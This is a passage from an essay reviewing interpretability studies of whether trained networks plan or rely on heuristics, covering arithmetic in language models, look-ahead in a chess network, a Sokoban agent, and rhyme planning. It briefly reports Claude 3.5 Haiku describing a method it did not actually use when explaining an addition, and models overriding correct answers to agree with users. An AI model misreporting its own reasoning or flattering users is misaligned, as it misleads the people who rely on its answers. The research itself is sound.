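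The rules also appeared early in training. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every version, so the rules were already the main mechanism by step 23,000. The small networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, eventually replaced their memorized answers with a general procedure.

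The difference may come from how the language models split numbers into tokens. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to use the digit-by-digit method taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that receive one digit at a time might solve the problem differently. If so, the input format can determine whether training produces a general procedure, even if that procedure would take little compute.

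Lindsey and colleagues found a more organized set of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the answer is near 92 and, in parallel, uses a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

The model uses the same stored fact in very different contexts. In one list of references, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the stored fact with the one for two numbers ending in 9, whose sum ends in 8, the model predicted 1998.

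Because of this reuse, the model doesn't need a separate rule for every context in which it adds. Schulz made a similar argument about animals, whose representations can replace many reflexes. But even the school method of addition doesn't compare alternatives, so games are a better place to look for run-time optimization.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search procedure written by its programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search procedure. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in one forward pass through 15 layers.

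The test for look-ahead used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player gives checkmate with a rook. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should need information about the third move to choose the first.

The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original. When they did this for the square where the third move would end, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. The most important other square, excluding those directly involved in the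 first move or the altered piece, had an average effect of 0.55.

Researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a random network.

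This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the future. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it also compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did, using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to play either of two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as expected if it compares the two lines.

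Cruz found signs that the network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, though the information is much weaker for more distant moves. The evidence for comparison is less clear than for look-ahead, because the effects were smaller and Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

The network had unusual help because its developers trained it to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version of the program. The finding shows that a network can learn to do some of the work of a search in one pass, but it's weaker evidence that training would produce look-ahead without a search to imitate. Vendrov raised much the same reservation about AlphaZero's network in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*.

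### Making plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. A box pushed into the wrong corner may be permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no search to imitate and no built-in model of how moves change the board. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times and keeps its activations from one round to the next, so it can perform more steps in a row than in a single pass.

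Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network first represented a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. It extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often extending several at once.

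Bush and colleagues tested whether these plans control the agent's behavior by designing levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with when they added random patterns of similar size.

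| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random pattern | Route of a box | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The plans therefore influence the agent's behaviour over many moves. The evidence that it also evaluates them is less direct, since it comes from examples in which the network dropped a bad route. Bush and colleagues found further support when they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. Its plans became more accurate, and it solved levels it would otherwise have failed, whereas a fixed rule that looked only at the current board would gain nothing from waiting. The agent's ability to benefit from extra time developed at about the same stage of training as its plans.

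Gradient-based training can therefore reach a planning procedure through small improvements, at least in this game. Bush and colleagues also report evidence that a network that doesn't repeat its layers plans in Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line, even though it produces only one token at a time. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, helping to produce a comparison that could end with "rabbit".

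When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They then added features for a new final word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the rabbit poem, this steering worked only at the line break.

Two candidate words can be active together without the model comparing the lines they would lead to. The model might select whichever word has the strongest links to the rhyme and the subject. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features.

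Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how common this kind of planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models, through circuits like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested more than ten model sizes from three families and found that only the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, relied on its early information about the rhyme. Probes could detect that information in all three families, and more clearly in larger models.

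A stricter definition of planning explains part of the disagreement. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same representation causes both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a" before it. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead, although steering could get them to plan more.

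A model can therefore have a rhyme in its activations without using it, and can use a rhyme that researchers add even if it doesn't normally select one itself. Disrupting the model's own representation better shows what it usually does than adding a new word, which tests what it is able to do.

### When a rule overrules the calculation

The fifth evolutionary prediction was that fixed rules fail when conditions change. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found something close to this in the same version of Leela. They worked out which move the network would have played if its computation had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have played the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, but it played a different move after the final layer.

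About 87% of the chess puzzles selected for close study involved a sacrifice. The network usually chose a quieter move instead of the winning one, although a separate part of its output rated the position after the winning move as better in 97% of cases. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had discovered was still working in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

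Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe moves. They tested this by steering it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the puzzles they had selected. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The preference for safety may still help in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the final layer 1670. With that gap, the full network should score about 97% of the points against the other version. The final layer does more than make the network cautious, so caution can't explain the whole gap, but removing the layer to save a few sacrifices would make the network play much worse overall.

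Most of the puzzle positions probably never occurred in training. If they had, the network would have been trained to play the winning move, since the search procedure that supplied its targets put an average of 93% of its weight on that move. A rule that suits ordinary games thus seems to fail in unusual ones, which fits the fifth prediction. But Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles that an earlier layer had solved, so their results can't show how often look-ahead itself fails in unfamiliar positions.

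Similar overrides occur in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's middle layers contained the right answer, but later layers replaced it after the prompt gave misleading examples, or because the model tended to agree with the user.

Changing the problem would be a more direct test. Bush and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving their Sokoban agent levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play. They show examples in which the agent adapted its plan, as a system that works out its moves should. Cruz suggests trying the chess network, Leela, on games with slightly different rules. If Leela's look-ahead is general, it should adjust better to a rule that changes only which moves are good than to one that changes how a piece moves, because Leela has components devoted to the movements of knights, bishops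 and rooks.

### Do these cases fit the evolutionary predictions?

The cases differ in several ways that the earlier sections connected to run-time optimization.

| Task | Variety of problems | Useful shortcuts | Steps in a row | Charge for computation | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Many sums, with much in common | Many, such as last digits and rough size | One pass | None | Many partial rules |
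| Chess | Enormous | Many, but they fail in some tactical positions | One pass of 15 layers | None | Look-ahead, with some evidence of comparison |
| Sokoban | Many different layouts | Few, since one bad push can be fatal | Three rounds per move, continuing from earlier moves | None for extra planning within the fixed rounds | Plans that the agent revises |
| Rhyming | Open-ended | Many common rhymes | One pass per token | None | Early choice of a rhyme in some models |

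This broadly fits the second prediction, that more varied tasks favour general procedures. The clearest example of planning is in Sokoban, where a rule that works in one layout can make another unsolvable. This also fits Vendrov's exception for tasks like random mazes. Arithmetic is also varied, but many sums share the same regularities, like the overlapping tasks in the earlier calculation.

The Sokoban agent can perform more computational steps in a row than a language model answering a sum in one pass, and this may instead be why it plans. The two systems also differ in training, size and input, and there are too few cases to tell which difference explains the pattern.

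These cases don't test the first prediction, that a higher penalty on thinking leads to simpler rules. Each network had a fixed amount of computation for each pass or move, and its developers didn't vary how heavily computation was penalized. Some models are trained with penalties on the length of their written reasoning, but shorter written reasoning doesn't show what happens inside each pass. The language models in these experiments also answered without writing out their reasoning, and they are far behind the leading systems of 2026. Reasoning systems can list and compare options in their text, so they may need less planning within a pass, or may use it differently.

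Jenner and colleagues picked positions in which look-ahead was likely, and Bush and colleagues picked a game that researchers use to study planning. These experiments show what training can produce, but planning might be much less common across a random sample of tasks.

A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could train several copies of the Sokoban agent, some on only ten levels and others on millions, with either one or three rounds of computation per move. They could also let the agents choose how many rounds to use and penalize some of them for each round. Steering the plans in every copy would show whether planning depends on the variety of levels, the number of serial steps or the penalty for computation.

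### Rules that guide a short search

In the evolutionary models, an animal usually either follows a rule or calculates, but a network can do both at once. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified Texas and then Austin, but also had a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changed its answer to Sacramento, so the two-step route affected the answer despite the shortcut.

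Rules can also guide a search, as Wentworth argued. A commenter on Vendrov's post expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to guide a much more efficient search. Vendrov agreed that networks might already do something like this.

Suppose a rule ranks the 30 legal moves in a chess position. Its first choice is the best move 80% of the time, its second 12%, its third 4%, and one of the other 27 the remaining 4%. If the network can reliably tell which of two moves is better, comparing the top two raises its accuracy from 80% to 92%, and adding the third raises it to 96%. Each of the other 27 moves adds only about 0.15 percentage points on average. If the computation needed to evaluate a move would raise accuracy by half a percentage point when used elsewhere, the network should compare only the top three.

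The benefit then has to outweigh the computation for each extra candidate, rather than once for a choice between a rule and a search. A better rule makes the first few comparisons more useful than the rest, but it also reduces how much any search can improve the result. If the rule's first choice were right 99.8% of the time, considering even a second candidate wouldn't be worth the computation.

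A short search can also miss good moves that the rule ranks low. If the best move is a sacrifice that the rule ranks tenth, a network that compares only three moves won't evaluate it. Sandmann and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reconnected Leela to its search procedure, which uses the network's move rankings to decide which moves to explore first. The final layer's rankings helped the search on puzzles that the network had already solved. On puzzles where the final layer had replaced the right move with a wrong one, the program could still find the winning move, but it needed more search than when it used the rankings from one layer earlier.
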